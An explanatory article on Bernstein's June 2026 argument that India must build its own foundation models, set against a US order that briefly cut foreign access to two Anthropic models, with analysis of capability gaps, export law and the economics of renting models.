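# Bernstein's June 2026 call for India to build its own foundation models

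## What the Bernstein report said

In June 2026 the brokerage Bernstein argued that India must build its own large language models (LLMs) or stay dependent on American and Chinese ones. LLMs are AI systems that read and write text. They are the most widely used kind of foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can use to build many different products. Indian companies have put most of their effort into the products. Bernstein's call came days after the US government had directed the American company Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models. That order set off calls in India for independent AI, according to Shaastra, the magazine of the engineering institute IIT Madras. Headline writers recast Bernstein's demand as a call for an Indian "DeepSeek", after the Chinese company whose cheap, freely downloadable models came close to the best American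 ones in January 2025.

The debate over whether India should build its own models predated Bernstein's report. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the IT services company Infosys, had championed India as the world's capital of AI use cases, a view that puts applications first. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026), published on 15 June, contrasted this view with a warning of "technological colonisation" from Vivek Raghavan of the Indian model developer Sarvam AI. The American order had lent weight to Raghavan's warning.

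### Bernstein and its clients

Bernstein took its present form in April 2024, when the French bank Societe Generale and the American asset manager AllianceBernstein launched it as a joint venture. It trades shares for clients and sells them research on listed companies. According to Societe Generale, it launched with over 750 employees and head offices in New York and London, and its clients were companies, financial institutions and institutional investors such as pension funds. The bank aimed to own the whole firm after five years.

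Clients of this kind pay for a view on where profits will go, so the word "must" is best read as part of a forecast about which part of the AI business will earn the money, together with a warning about politics. A fund manager in London cannot build an Indian language model, but can sell shares in an Indian IT services company if its customers seem likely to spend their money on AI models instead. Analysts who follow technology companies know a good deal about where profits will go, but they have no special authority on American export rules or on what it takes to train a model. Outlook Business, which published the fullest account of the report, mentions no cost estimate, chip count or test of the models India already has.

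Bernstein had already warned of a "strategic tech crisis" in India in September 2025, according to Slashdot's *India's AI Story Is 'All Talk, Little Substance,' Says Bernstein*.

### One report, two rounds of coverage

The press accounts don't give the report's title, authors or publication date, but it came out between 12 and 22 June. Bernstein cited the restriction on Anthropic's models, which TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) traces to a statement by Anthropic on 12 June, and the earliest coverage of the report dates from 22 June.

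The Indian news agency IANS sent out a dispatch from New Delhi that day. New India Abroad reprinted it as *India must build foundational AI models to avoid foreign dependence*, and NewKerala's version, *India Must Build Its Own AI Models to Avoid Foreign Dependence* (2026), includes the dispatch's date. Outlook Business ran a longer account the same day. Coverage resumed six days later with Business Today's *India needs its own DeepSeek to avoid AI dependence, warns Bernstein* (2026). On 29 June, Das (2026) covered the report for Business Today in *China's AI price war is exposing India's biggest weakness*, and Kanchwala covered it for the Free Press Journal in *India Risks Permanent Dependence On Foreign AI Tools*.

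The later articles probably describe the same Bernstein report as the earlier ones, because their content overlaps. Both rounds of coverage include the comparison of AI with fighter jets, the American restrictions as the occasion for the report, and the explanation that India grew IT services companies where other countries grew consumer internet platforms. On 22 June, New India Abroad and Outlook Business reported the warning about falling "one or two generations" behind, and Das reported it again on 29 June. Outlook Business also reported the statement that India's lack of a competitive model is "structural", as did Kanchwala a week later.

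In the later round of coverage, Kanchwala adds the phrase "intelligence layer" and a passage on why the IT services model may fail in AI, and Das draws a fuller contrast with China's internet companies. None of this contradicts the earlier accounts, and reporters could easily pick different extracts from one long report. Das calls Bernstein's a "separate report" to distinguish it from one by Jefferies, another brokerage, on Chinese AI prices. Bernstein probably issued one report, which the press covered twice, though it may also have issued a short follow-up note repeating the argument.

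Bernstein produced a separate report the same month on the world market for AI. The news agency ANI described it on 18 June in *AI Market to Split Between Premium and Low-Cost Models* (2026). It is relevant to the argument about India at one point, where Bernstein warns of India falling behind.

### What lies beneath a hospital's chatbot

The report's argument depends on who controls each part of an AI product. For example, suppose a hospital in Pune wants a chatbot that answers patients' questions in Marathi, Hindi and English, such as when to come back for a new dressing or whether to take a tablet with food.

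The patient sees the application. It consists of the chat window, a link to the appointment book, and standing instructions, such as sending anyone with chest pain to a doctor. An Indian software company can write all of this. Chatbots, coding tools and business software like this make up the application layer, and they depend on an LLM to understand and write language. When a patient asks a question, the application adds its instructions and the relevant lines of the patient's record, then sends the whole text to the LLM.

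The model splits the text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word. It uses these to calculate which token should come next, adds that token to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The calculation uses the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. Deloitte, in a paper with the Indian industry body Nasscom, put the number for OpenAI's GPT-4 at one trillion.

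The model runs on chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and American companies supply the advanced ones. Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) says India also gets its software frameworks, the standard code engineers use to train and run models, from abroad. With an Indian model running on imported chips, the hospital would therefore no longer need a foreign model supplier but would still depend on a foreign chip supplier.

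The model acquires its abilities in two stages. In pre-training, which takes the most chips, time and money, it learns to predict text from a very large collection. Whoever does the pre-training chooses that collection, and so decides how much Marathi or Indian medical writing it includes. In post-training, which needs far less of all three, engineers show the model examples of good answers, or reward it for producing them, until it follows instructions, reasons better or handles a particular field. The hospital's supplier could post-train a model on a few thousand discharge notes with example replies in Marathi, but it could not repeat the pre-training and would have to accept most of the gaps left by that stage.

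How much of this the hospital's side controls depends on the terms on which it gets the model. Under hosted access, the parameters stay on the provider's servers. The chatbot sends each question over the internet and receives an answer, and the hospital's side pays by the token. Some providers let customers adapt a hosted model, but the adapted copy also stays on the provider's servers. The provider can raise the price, and if it retires the model or obeys a government order to shut out Indian users, the chatbot in Pune stops answering. TechRepublic names banks, telecoms and public agencies among the organisations that face this risk.

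The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, and anyone with the hardware can run a copy. The hospital's supplier downloads the file, installs it in an Indian data centre and post-trains it there. No foreign company can switch that copy off. IMA India, a business advisory body, describes this as a third path for Indian firms, between training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) from scratch and renting one indefinitely. But the developer might not publish the parameters of its next model, and the supplier, who usually lacks the training data and the full recipe, cannot build that model itself. The chatbot would then keep working, but only at the level of the last open-weight release.

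Hosted and open-weight models overlap more in practice than this suggests. 凤凰网's *印度要搞自主AI* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site that relays figures from Nikkei Asia, reports that Microsoft sells access to DeepSeek's models from its own service in southern India. A hospital that used this service would be using a Chinese model hosted in India by an American company. If Microsoft withdrew, the supplier could download the same parameters and run them elsewhere, which it could not do with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

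The price gap explains much of the attraction. In those figures, from July 2026, a million input tokens cost $0.19 to $1.74 with the DeepSeek models and $5 to $12 with the GPT-5.5 series, while a million output tokens cost $0.51 to $5.40 with DeepSeek and $30 to $54 with GPT-5.5. If the Pune chatbot held 10,000 conversations a day, each with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, it would use 20 million input and 5 million output tokens a day. That would cost roughly $6 to $62 a day with DeepSeek or $250 to $510 with GPT-5.5. KrASIA's *Indian companies look to Chinese LLMs as AI costs bite* describes Indian companies' growing reliance on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, despite the long history of standoffs between India and China.

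### The argument in five steps

Bernstein's reasoning, put together from the press accounts, runs as follows.

1. Access to frontier models is becoming a matter of state policy. In Outlook Business's account, Bernstein described a progression: governments restricted critical minerals and chip-making equipment, then GPUs, and now the models themselves. New India Abroad adds nuclear energy and defence systems as precedents. The pattern for hardware is long, but at the level of models Bernstein had a single fresh case, the order to Anthropic. Models also differ from jets in a way that cuts both ways. A provider can end hosted access in an afternoon, whereas a country that has bought an aircraft keeps it. A published open-weight model is harder to take back than either.

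2. India could therefore end up one or two generations behind. New India Abroad spells out the mechanism: Indian companies with deep engineering talent would have to build on older models while startups elsewhere used the newest. Neither it nor Outlook Business nor Das reports how long a generation lasts or how Bernstein arrived at the number. The damage would also depend on the task. A chatbot that reminds patients about dressings loses little by running on last year's model, while a company that sells automated programming to American clients could lose its business. Bernstein's own report on the world market points the same way. Once AI is "good enough" for a given use, it expects price and availability to decide who wins, with frontier models serving the specialised and complex work. That weakens the warning for ordinary uses, though availability is the very thing an access ban would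 take away.

3. Control of the model matters more than ownership of applications. Kanchwala reports the reasoning: Indian technology companies prospered by building on platforms that others had made, but AI shifts the value towards whoever owns the foundation model. Two claims sit together here. One concerns security, that a foreign owner or its government can cut off an Indian product. The other concerns profit, that the owner of the model will keep most of the earnings. They can come apart. If the Pune supplier can replace one model with another in a week, no single provider has much hold over it in either respect; if every adequate model comes from two countries that both restrict access, the security claim stands even where competition among providers has kept prices low.

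4. India's lack of a "DeepSeek moment" is structural. In Outlook Business's account, India built no large search engines, social networks or messaging services, and so lacks the organised datasets that training at scale requires; years of growth through services also held back research and talent. New India Abroad reports a further link that makes the argument sharper. The shortage of data, in Bernstein's telling, is what led policymakers and industry leaders to say that India should concentrate on applications. On that view Nilekani's position is a consequence of the weakness, and Bernstein declines to treat it as a strategy.

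5. The remedy starts with domain-specific models, which developers train or adapt for one field using data that others do not have. New India Abroad lists health care, industrials and defence; Das has health care, manufacturing, financial services and industrial automation. Das adds that India need not immediately replicate OpenAI or DeepSeek. The accounts leave open whether such a model would be Indian from pre-training onwards or a foreign open-weight model with Indian post-training. The difference is large. A hospital model that started life as a DeepSeek download would be safe from disconnection, but its foundation would still be borrowed, which is what Bernstein objects to.

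Bernstein qualified the third step by acknowledging that building applications on foreign LLMs and investing in data centres have value, as both Outlook Business and Kanchwala report. It criticises India for stopping there.

Some of this is reporters' paraphrase of Bernstein, and the table separates it from the wording that the accounts quote directly.

| Part of the argument | Bernstein's words as quoted | In reporters' paraphrase |
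|---|---|---|
| 1. State policy | Outlook Business: "foundational models will no longer be SaaS products, but critical resources"; New India Abroad: "AI is the next fighter jet" | The progression from minerals to chips to models |
| 2. Falling behind | New India Abroad: "one or two generations" | That access could end overnight |
| 3. Control of the model | Outlook Business: "effectively outsourcing the core AI models"; Kanchwala: "intelligence layer" | That value moves from applications to models |
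| 4. Structural gap | Outlook Business: "India's absence of a DeepSeek moment is structural rather than a thought-out strategy" | The missing platforms, datasets and talent |
| 5. Remedy | None | Domain-specific models and the lists of fields |
| Concession | None | The value of applications and data centres |

("SaaS", software as a service, means programs that customers rent online.) The report's diagnosis is better documented than its proposed remedies. Outlook Business, New India Abroad and Das all paraphrase the fifth step, on domain-specific models, and list different fields, so its exact wording is uncertain.

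Business Today and Kanchwala both write that India risks becoming "permanently" dependent, but neither presents the word as a quotation from Bernstein. Outlook Business reports that Bernstein wants India to reduce its dependence gradually, which makes sense only if the dependence can still be undone.

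## Can access to foreign models be cut off?

On 12 June 2026, the US government stopped all foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It allowed access again on 30 June. Bernstein's report came out after the ban began but before it was lifted.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

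The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, nearly 3 am on Saturday in India. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

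The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

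The department had never before treated an AI model as a controlled item, or the use of software over the internet as an export. It had concluded in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such use was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it the power to treat it as one. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter required a licence for every foreigner, which shut out programmers in Bengaluru. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

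The letter was also quick to issue. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export control office. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler told a congressional committee in July that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It said the method was narrow and that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same work. Anthropic argued that almost no company could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a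 transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

Four members of Congress from both parties pressed the department on the same points in a letter on 18 June, asking whether unrestricted models had the same capability, what would lead the department to lift the requirement, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

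Access returned in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said these partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the original letter on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide from the next day. Anthropic was then still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners, including foreign ones.

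In exchange for the model's return, Anthropic agreed to search for weaknesses and fix them, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's own list of commitments also includes giving officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and computing power to test them. Anthropic also trained a new filter that stops the reported method in over 99% of cases.

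That filter also catches more of ordinary programmers' harmless coding and debugging requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Indian software companies therefore got back a slightly less useful product than the one they had lost. It was unclear at the time which of these changes satisfied the department, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

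### What Indian users lost

India had more at stake than any other foreign country. It accounted for 5.8% of the use of Anthropic's chatbot site, second only to the United States, according to The Crossbill. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reported that Anthropic's Indian revenue had doubled since October 2025. On 11 June, the day before the order, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, announced that it would train 50,000 employees on Claude.

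The Next Web overstated the damage when it described the TCS deal as "in limbo", because TCS could still train its staff on Opus 4.8. The hospital chatbot in Pune would also have kept answering patients if it had run on that model. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short for many companies to build anything important on it. Analysts told Business Today (2026) that they expected no immediate disruption, because most Indian partnerships with AI developers were still moving from pilots to full use. The large IT companies had also spread their risk. TCS worked with OpenAI and the French developer Mistral as well as Anthropic, while Wipro and Tech Mahindra used OpenAI's models through Microsoft.

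Some software did face trouble. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* singles out products that automatically adopt a developer's newest model. It also warns that a company may have to check its data rules and its promises to customers before sending their work to a different model.

Mythos 5 was harder to replace, since Anthropic rates it above every other model at finding software vulnerabilities. Bloomberg Government's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that in April, Razorpay, Pine Labs and Paytm's parent company were asking Anthropic to let them test their own systems for vulnerabilities with an earlier version. Anthropic was already limiting access, although Washington had not ordered it to. India was among the first countries to receive wider access in early June, according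 to Jaishankar and Bean's *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation*, but the order then ended that access.

American customers lost both models too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors. The American losses are a common but weak reason for thinking that India has little to fear. The order applied only to foreigners, and Americans lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. A provider that verified nationality would have kept its American customers and cut off the Indian ones. Indian companies would then have competed against rivals who still had the model, and fewer Americans would have had a reason to demand its return. The exemption of 26 June was a small step in that direction. For four days, selected American organisations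 could use Mythos 5 while the licence requirement still covered most of the world.

Such a division would affect IT services companies most. An American bank might use Fable 5 at its head office but be unable to give it to the engineers in India who maintain its software. One analyst told Business Today that clients might become more cautious about investing in AI tools if they couldn't use the same model in all their offices.

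Customers could still turn to rival American models. On the night of the order, Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that GPT-5.5 was under no similar control. By the end of June, however, OpenAI had released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of approved customers after a request from the US government, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The general release followed on 9 July. For a few days, most of the world had access to neither company's newest model, though GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 remained on sale.

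### How long is a generation?

The press accounts don't define Bernstein's "one or two generations". Judging by developers' version numbers, two generations could mean four months or almost five years. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Anthropic took 14 months to go from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5, but between November 2025 and May 2026 it released Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, roughly one every two months.

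The research group Epoch AI publishes a firmer measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score. Not every model has been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. This puts all the models on one scale, even those with no benchmarks in common. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

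Epoch AI estimated the pace of progress by drawing a straight line through the 13 models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by about 14 points a year, so a 14-point gap represents about 12 months of progress. Fable 5 scored 162.5, the highest of any model in June. The table shows how far behind Fable 5 an Indian customer would have been under narrower and broader blocks.

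| What the customer cannot use | A model still available | Score | Points behind Fable 5 | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as in June | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | Less than 1 |
| The same, but the customer stays with Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 4.8 | 4 |
| All American models | Qwen3.7-Max, from China's Alibaba | 153.6 | 8.9 | 8 |
| All hosted models, American and Chinese | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, downloaded beforehand | 149.2 | 13.2 | 11 |

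The first row describes what actually happened, and the loss is tiny. The 0.8-point gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro amounts to about three weeks of progress, and Epoch's margins of error for the two scores overlap almost completely, so the index can't reliably separate them. Customers who stayed with Anthropic fell back four months. New records came every 53 days on average over the period Epoch measured, so four months is about two record-setting models. If each of those counts as a generation, Bernstein's "one or two generations" fits the June episode, but only for customers who did not switch.

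Release dates give similar results for the wider gaps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores slightly below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released ten months before Fable 5 appeared.

Suppose instead that Washington had permanently closed every new American model to foreigners but left the older ones on sale. Indian customers would have started three weeks behind, with GPT-5.5 Pro, and fallen another month behind every month until a Chinese model overtook it. That would probably have happened soon, since Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 157.3 in mid-July, about four months behind Fable 5. On these figures, Chinese models would have limited India's lag to between four and eight months, if their developers kept pace and kept supplying foreigners.

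Bernstein's warning becomes serious if China closes its models too. India would then have only the open-weight models already downloaded and whatever its own developers could build. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the lag would start at 11 months and pass two years about 13 months later. At the recent pace, two years amounts to 28 points, more than the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

These conversions are rough. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on such measures, compares the index with IQ because its intervals depend on the assumptions of the statistical model. Ten points at the top may therefore not represent the same gain as ten lower down. If progress speeds up, a month's delay will mean a larger gap in capability than it did in June. An average over many tests can also hide a large gap in one skill. Epoch's data contain no score for Mythos 5, so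 the index can't show what an Indian payment company lost when it could no longer use that model to search its own systems for weaknesses.

### Fighter jets and downloads

Outlook Business attributes to Bernstein a sequence of restrictions that runs from critical minerals through chip-making equipment and GPUs to models. The actual pattern is less orderly. China dominates the supply of critical minerals, while the United States has led the controls on AI chips, and the American government does not always tighten its controls. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, pointed out on the night of the order that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while it barred Britain from the best American models. Hosted models also differ from minerals, machines and chips, which are physical goods that officials can stop at a port. To restrict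 a hosted model, the Commerce Department had to treat an answer sent over the internet as an export, which contradicted its own published opinions.

Bernstein's comparison of AI with fighter jets, quoted in New India Abroad, fits in some respects. Only a few countries can build the best fighters or the best models. The seller's government decides who may buy, attaches conditions, and can refuse friendly countries as well as hostile ones. Like controls on jets, the June order was based partly on a fear of military use.

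Bernstein's comparison with fighter jets understates the risk of being cut off in one respect. After a quarrel with the supplier, an air force can keep flying its jets for as long as the spare parts last, but a country would lose access to a hosted model immediately. A fighter can also serve for decades, while a model falls noticeably behind within a year, so India would need a steady supply of new models rather than a single purchase.

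Open-weight models are safer from a cutoff than jets, since a downloaded copy needs no spare parts and nobody can take it back. Encryption software may be a better precedent. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, recalled that American attempts to restrict its export in the 1990s had generally failed. Governments can still stop developers from publishing the next model, which is why the subject came up in talks between Indian and American specialists before the June order. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recorded a strong view among participants that export controls should not apply to open-weight models, which many Indian developers were already building on. Indian companies can also use Chinese open-weight models, though this would make them dependent in a different way.

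A ban also costs the seller more than a refused jet sale does. Anthropic had sold Fable 5 to a mass market and was preparing to go public. Fortune (2026) listed the possibility that the government might turn its models off again among the threats to that plan. American companies therefore have strong reasons to resist such orders, which gives Indian customers some protection but no right to access.

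### Could it happen again?

The order might have been part of a feud between the Trump administration and Anthropic. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that the Pentagon wanted, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Ball said he couldn't tell whether the June order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or came from an extreme view of national security. If it was part of a feud, Bernstein generalised from a bad example, because the order is then weak evidence about whether access to OpenAI's or Google's models would be cut off.

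That explanation is hard to accept in full. OpenAI had no such dispute with the government in these accounts, but it also held back GPT-5.6 when officials asked. An executive order of 2 June had already set out a voluntary arrangement under which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree on "trusted partners" for early access. Foreign customers who are not trusted partners must wait. At the pace Epoch measured, 30 days of progress amounts to a little over one point on the index, so a 30-day wait would harm India far less than a ban.

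The arrangement is voluntary, but the June letter gives companies a reason to comply. Kessler told the committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the procedure in the executive order. He also expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models. Lutnick restored access to two models when he withdrew the letter, but he kept the power to issue another letter.

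The next large American measure was a rule on remote access to advanced computing, which BIS issued in November. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. India is not one of the five, and the rule does not restrict the use of models such as Claude. But it shows that BIS is writing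 general rules about remote access, where the June letter had the weakest legal basis.

India had meanwhile asked for a promise, and at a summit in Washington on 25 June, while Fable 5 was still off, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, said American officials had told India that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". He added, "I think that was ensured," according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. An Indian official's recollection of a meeting offers little protection against a letter that BIS can issue without consulting the State Department. The wording also covers only technology that India already has. Bernstein's warning about generations concerns future models, all of which the United States could withhold without breaking this promise.

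Krishnan didn't treat the assurance as enough either, saying in the same remarks that countries need at least three or four reliable suppliers for a range of technologies. The Indian government had responded to the order by asking its policy think tank, NITI Aayog, to find gaps in the country's AI strategy, the Free Press Journal reported.

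## Is it enough to own the applications?

Bernstein expects India to lose money by depending on foreign models, even if no government cuts off Indian users again. It argues that AI shifts profit from companies that build applications to those that own the underlying models. This claim needs separate evidence, because even a reliable supplier can take most of the earnings.

### How Indian IT companies earned their money

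India's IT services companies grew by working on technology that mostly belonged to others. Business Today's *How India's IT sector is facing up to the AI threat* describes how they won contracts in the United States or Europe, sent the work to India, added people and billed more hours. The industry grew this way to about $300 billion and six million employees.

A bank that bought an American database still had to pay someone to connect it to its older systems and keep it running. The owners of the technology had little reason to compete for this work. The database company, for example, earned more by selling another licence than by hiring thousands of engineers. New platforms therefore brought new work to Indian companies.

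According to Kanchwala, Bernstein thinks AI breaks this arrangement because the model becomes the core engine of digital services. An LLM can do some of the work that engineers used to bill for. An American insurer that once bought 100 hours of software testing from Bengaluru might now buy 40 and spend part of the saving on tokens from Anthropic or OpenAI.

The company that supplies the hospital chatbot in Pune loses no billable hours to AI and has a new product to sell, but it must rent the model inside. An Indian model might lower that rent, but it would do much less for the IT services company. The insurer would still choose whichever model wrote the best tests, so an Indian developer would have to beat the American ones at programming to earn the money. In the article that KrASIA republished, Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes India's ambitions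 for sovereign LLMs as limited to domestic use. A model for the home market can't recover the profits that Indian companies lose on exports.

### Bernstein's earlier warnings

Bernstein had already made the argument about profit in a September 2025 note to clients, quoted by Slashdot. In it, Bernstein attacked the low prices at which American AI companies were entering India. Perplexity, an AI search company, offered a free year of its paid service to the 350 million subscribers of Airtel, a telecoms company. OpenAI introduced an Indian subscription at about $5 a month, compared with $20 in the United States.

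Bernstein called this predatory pricing: selling cheaply to drive out rivals, then charging more once they are gone. The tactic is profitable only if new rivals can't enter when the price rises. Bernstein itself wondered whether DeepSeek might one day bring a product to India, according to Lokmat Times' *Bernstein cautions Indian digital creators on possible re-entry of Chinese firms*. A Chinese entrant would make it harder for the American companies to raise prices later. That would help Indian companies that rent models but hurt those trying to sell their own.

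In the same note, Bernstein compared private investment in AI between 2013 and 2024. India received $11.29 billion, China $119 billion and the United States $471 billion, about 42 times as much as India. Bernstein was unimpressed by OpenAI's plans for an Indian office and possibly a data centre. "Anyone, we repeat anyone, can build a data center," it wrote, and predicted that Indian entrepreneurs would be left "piggybacking on the US foundation models or maybe even the Chinese".

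Outlook Business' *OpenAI, Google & Perplexity's Entry Puts India's Tech Sovereignty at Risk* gives the same investment figures, so it probably describes the same note. According to the article, as general models improve, rivals can more easily copy an application built on them, and its maker has to compete on price, while the data, revenue and intellectual property build up with the model's owner. Bernstein cited experiments in which general models, given data and instructions from a particular field, rivalled specialist ones.

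Those experiments raise doubts about Bernstein's June 2026 recommendation that India start with domain-specific models for fields such as health care. If a general model can match a specialist one after a customer supplies the right data, the specialist model may not earn much either. The owner of the data is in a better position, since the general model needed that data to catch up.

In 2025 Bernstein also asked the government to reserve critical AI development and public purchasing for domestic companies, keep data in the country, and require at least 51% Indian ownership of certain AI operations. Keeping data in India would do little to change who earns the money. Microsoft already sells access to DeepSeek's models from southern India, and the earnings still go to Microsoft. An ownership rule would more directly shift profit to Indian owners, if foreign companies agreed to operate under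 it.

Bernstein took the argument to Prime Minister Narendra Modi in an open letter of 23 April 2026. The analysts Venugopal Garre and Nikhil Arela covered eight subjects, including farming, energy and railways, but Moneylife's *Bernstein Writes Open Letter to PM Modi* (2026) calls the warning on AI the sharpest. They wrote that automation directly threatens the work of 10 to 15 million people. That is more than the IT industry's six million because it includes outsourced back-office work and global capability centres, the offices in India where foreign companies employ their own staff. They also warned that India could become a "permanent consumer" of AI if its data kept training foreign models while it built none of its own.

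The letter called for Indian foundation models and more computing capacity. It also proposed that global AI companies list in India and share half the value with the public. That would give Indians part of the profit even if India never trained a competitive model. But neither proposal would save many of the exposed jobs. A good Indian model would automate the same back-office work as an American one, and a model developer employs far fewer people than the offices it replaces.

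By June, Bernstein wanted India to "restrict or pace access to global AI models" while directing money and talent towards Indian ones. The quotation comes from Jindal Global University's summary of an Economic Times article, *Bernstein Warns India Risks "AI Blackout" Without Sovereign AI Stack*. The summary also reports a comparison with China's "Great Firewall", which blocks foreign websites. These restrictions might help Indian model developers find customers, but they would also force Indian application companies to use weaker models than their foreign rivals, which is the harm Bernstein fears from an American ban.

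### A company that rents its model

An invented example shows how much the supplier's price matters. For every ₹100 an Indian software company earns from an AI product, it pays ₹40 for model use and ₹45 for everything else, such as salaries and marketing, and keeps ₹15. In the table, its revenue and other costs stay the same.

| What changes | Paid for model use | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ₹40 | ₹15 |
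| Model price rises by 25% | ₹50 | ₹5 |
| Model price rises by 37.5% | ₹55 | ₹0 |
| Model price falls to a quarter | ₹10 | ₹45 |
| Model price halves, but the product uses three times as many tokens | ₹60 | Loss of ₹5 |

A 25% price rise, from ₹40 to ₹50, takes two-thirds of the company's profit. Whether the supplier can impose it depends on the company's alternatives. If only one model is good enough, the company must pay ₹50 or close the product. If a second supplier offers an equally good model for ₹40 and switching costs ₹3 in engineering time, the company will leave if the first supplier raises its price by more than ₹3. Dependence therefore costs most where suppliers are few or switching is expensive.

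The fall to a quarter of the price is realistic. Das reports that the brokerage Jefferies estimates one Chinese model, GLM-5.2, costs about a quarter as much per token as Anthropic's leading systems. But the company would probably not keep the extra ₹30 for long, because its competitors can rent the same cheap model and one of them will cut its price to win customers. If competition pushed profit back to ₹15, the company would charge ₹70 for the same product, and the whole saving would go to its customers. To keep more of the saving, it needs something competitors can't rent, such as a sales network in small towns or hospital records that only it may use.

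The example is consistent with both sides of the Indian debate. Bernstein is right if a few suppliers control the models that customers need. If many suppliers offer adequate models, model owners lose that control, but application companies get the profit only if they have something scarce of their own.

In a report on the world market, also from June 2026, Bernstein expects consumer uses such as ordering bubble tea or booking a hotel room to become commodities fairly quickly, according to *AI Market to Split Between Premium and Low-Cost Models*. Coding, financial modelling and advanced scientific research would still need frontier models, for which American companies could charge a premium. Since India's IT companies sell coding, this forecast makes Bernstein's warning strongest for the export industry and weakest for the everyday applications that most Indians would use.

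### The case for building applications

Nandan Nilekani instead expects more of the value to shift to applications. He said at a policy conference in August 2026, after the American order had ended, that bigger models, computing power and data centres would eventually become a commodity. Free Press Journal's *India Can Become Global AI Use-Case Capital, Not Just Chip Hub* (2026) gives two reasons to think India would do well in applications. The country has experience of running digital public services for hundreds of millions of people, and its users need AI that works by voice and in Indian languages.

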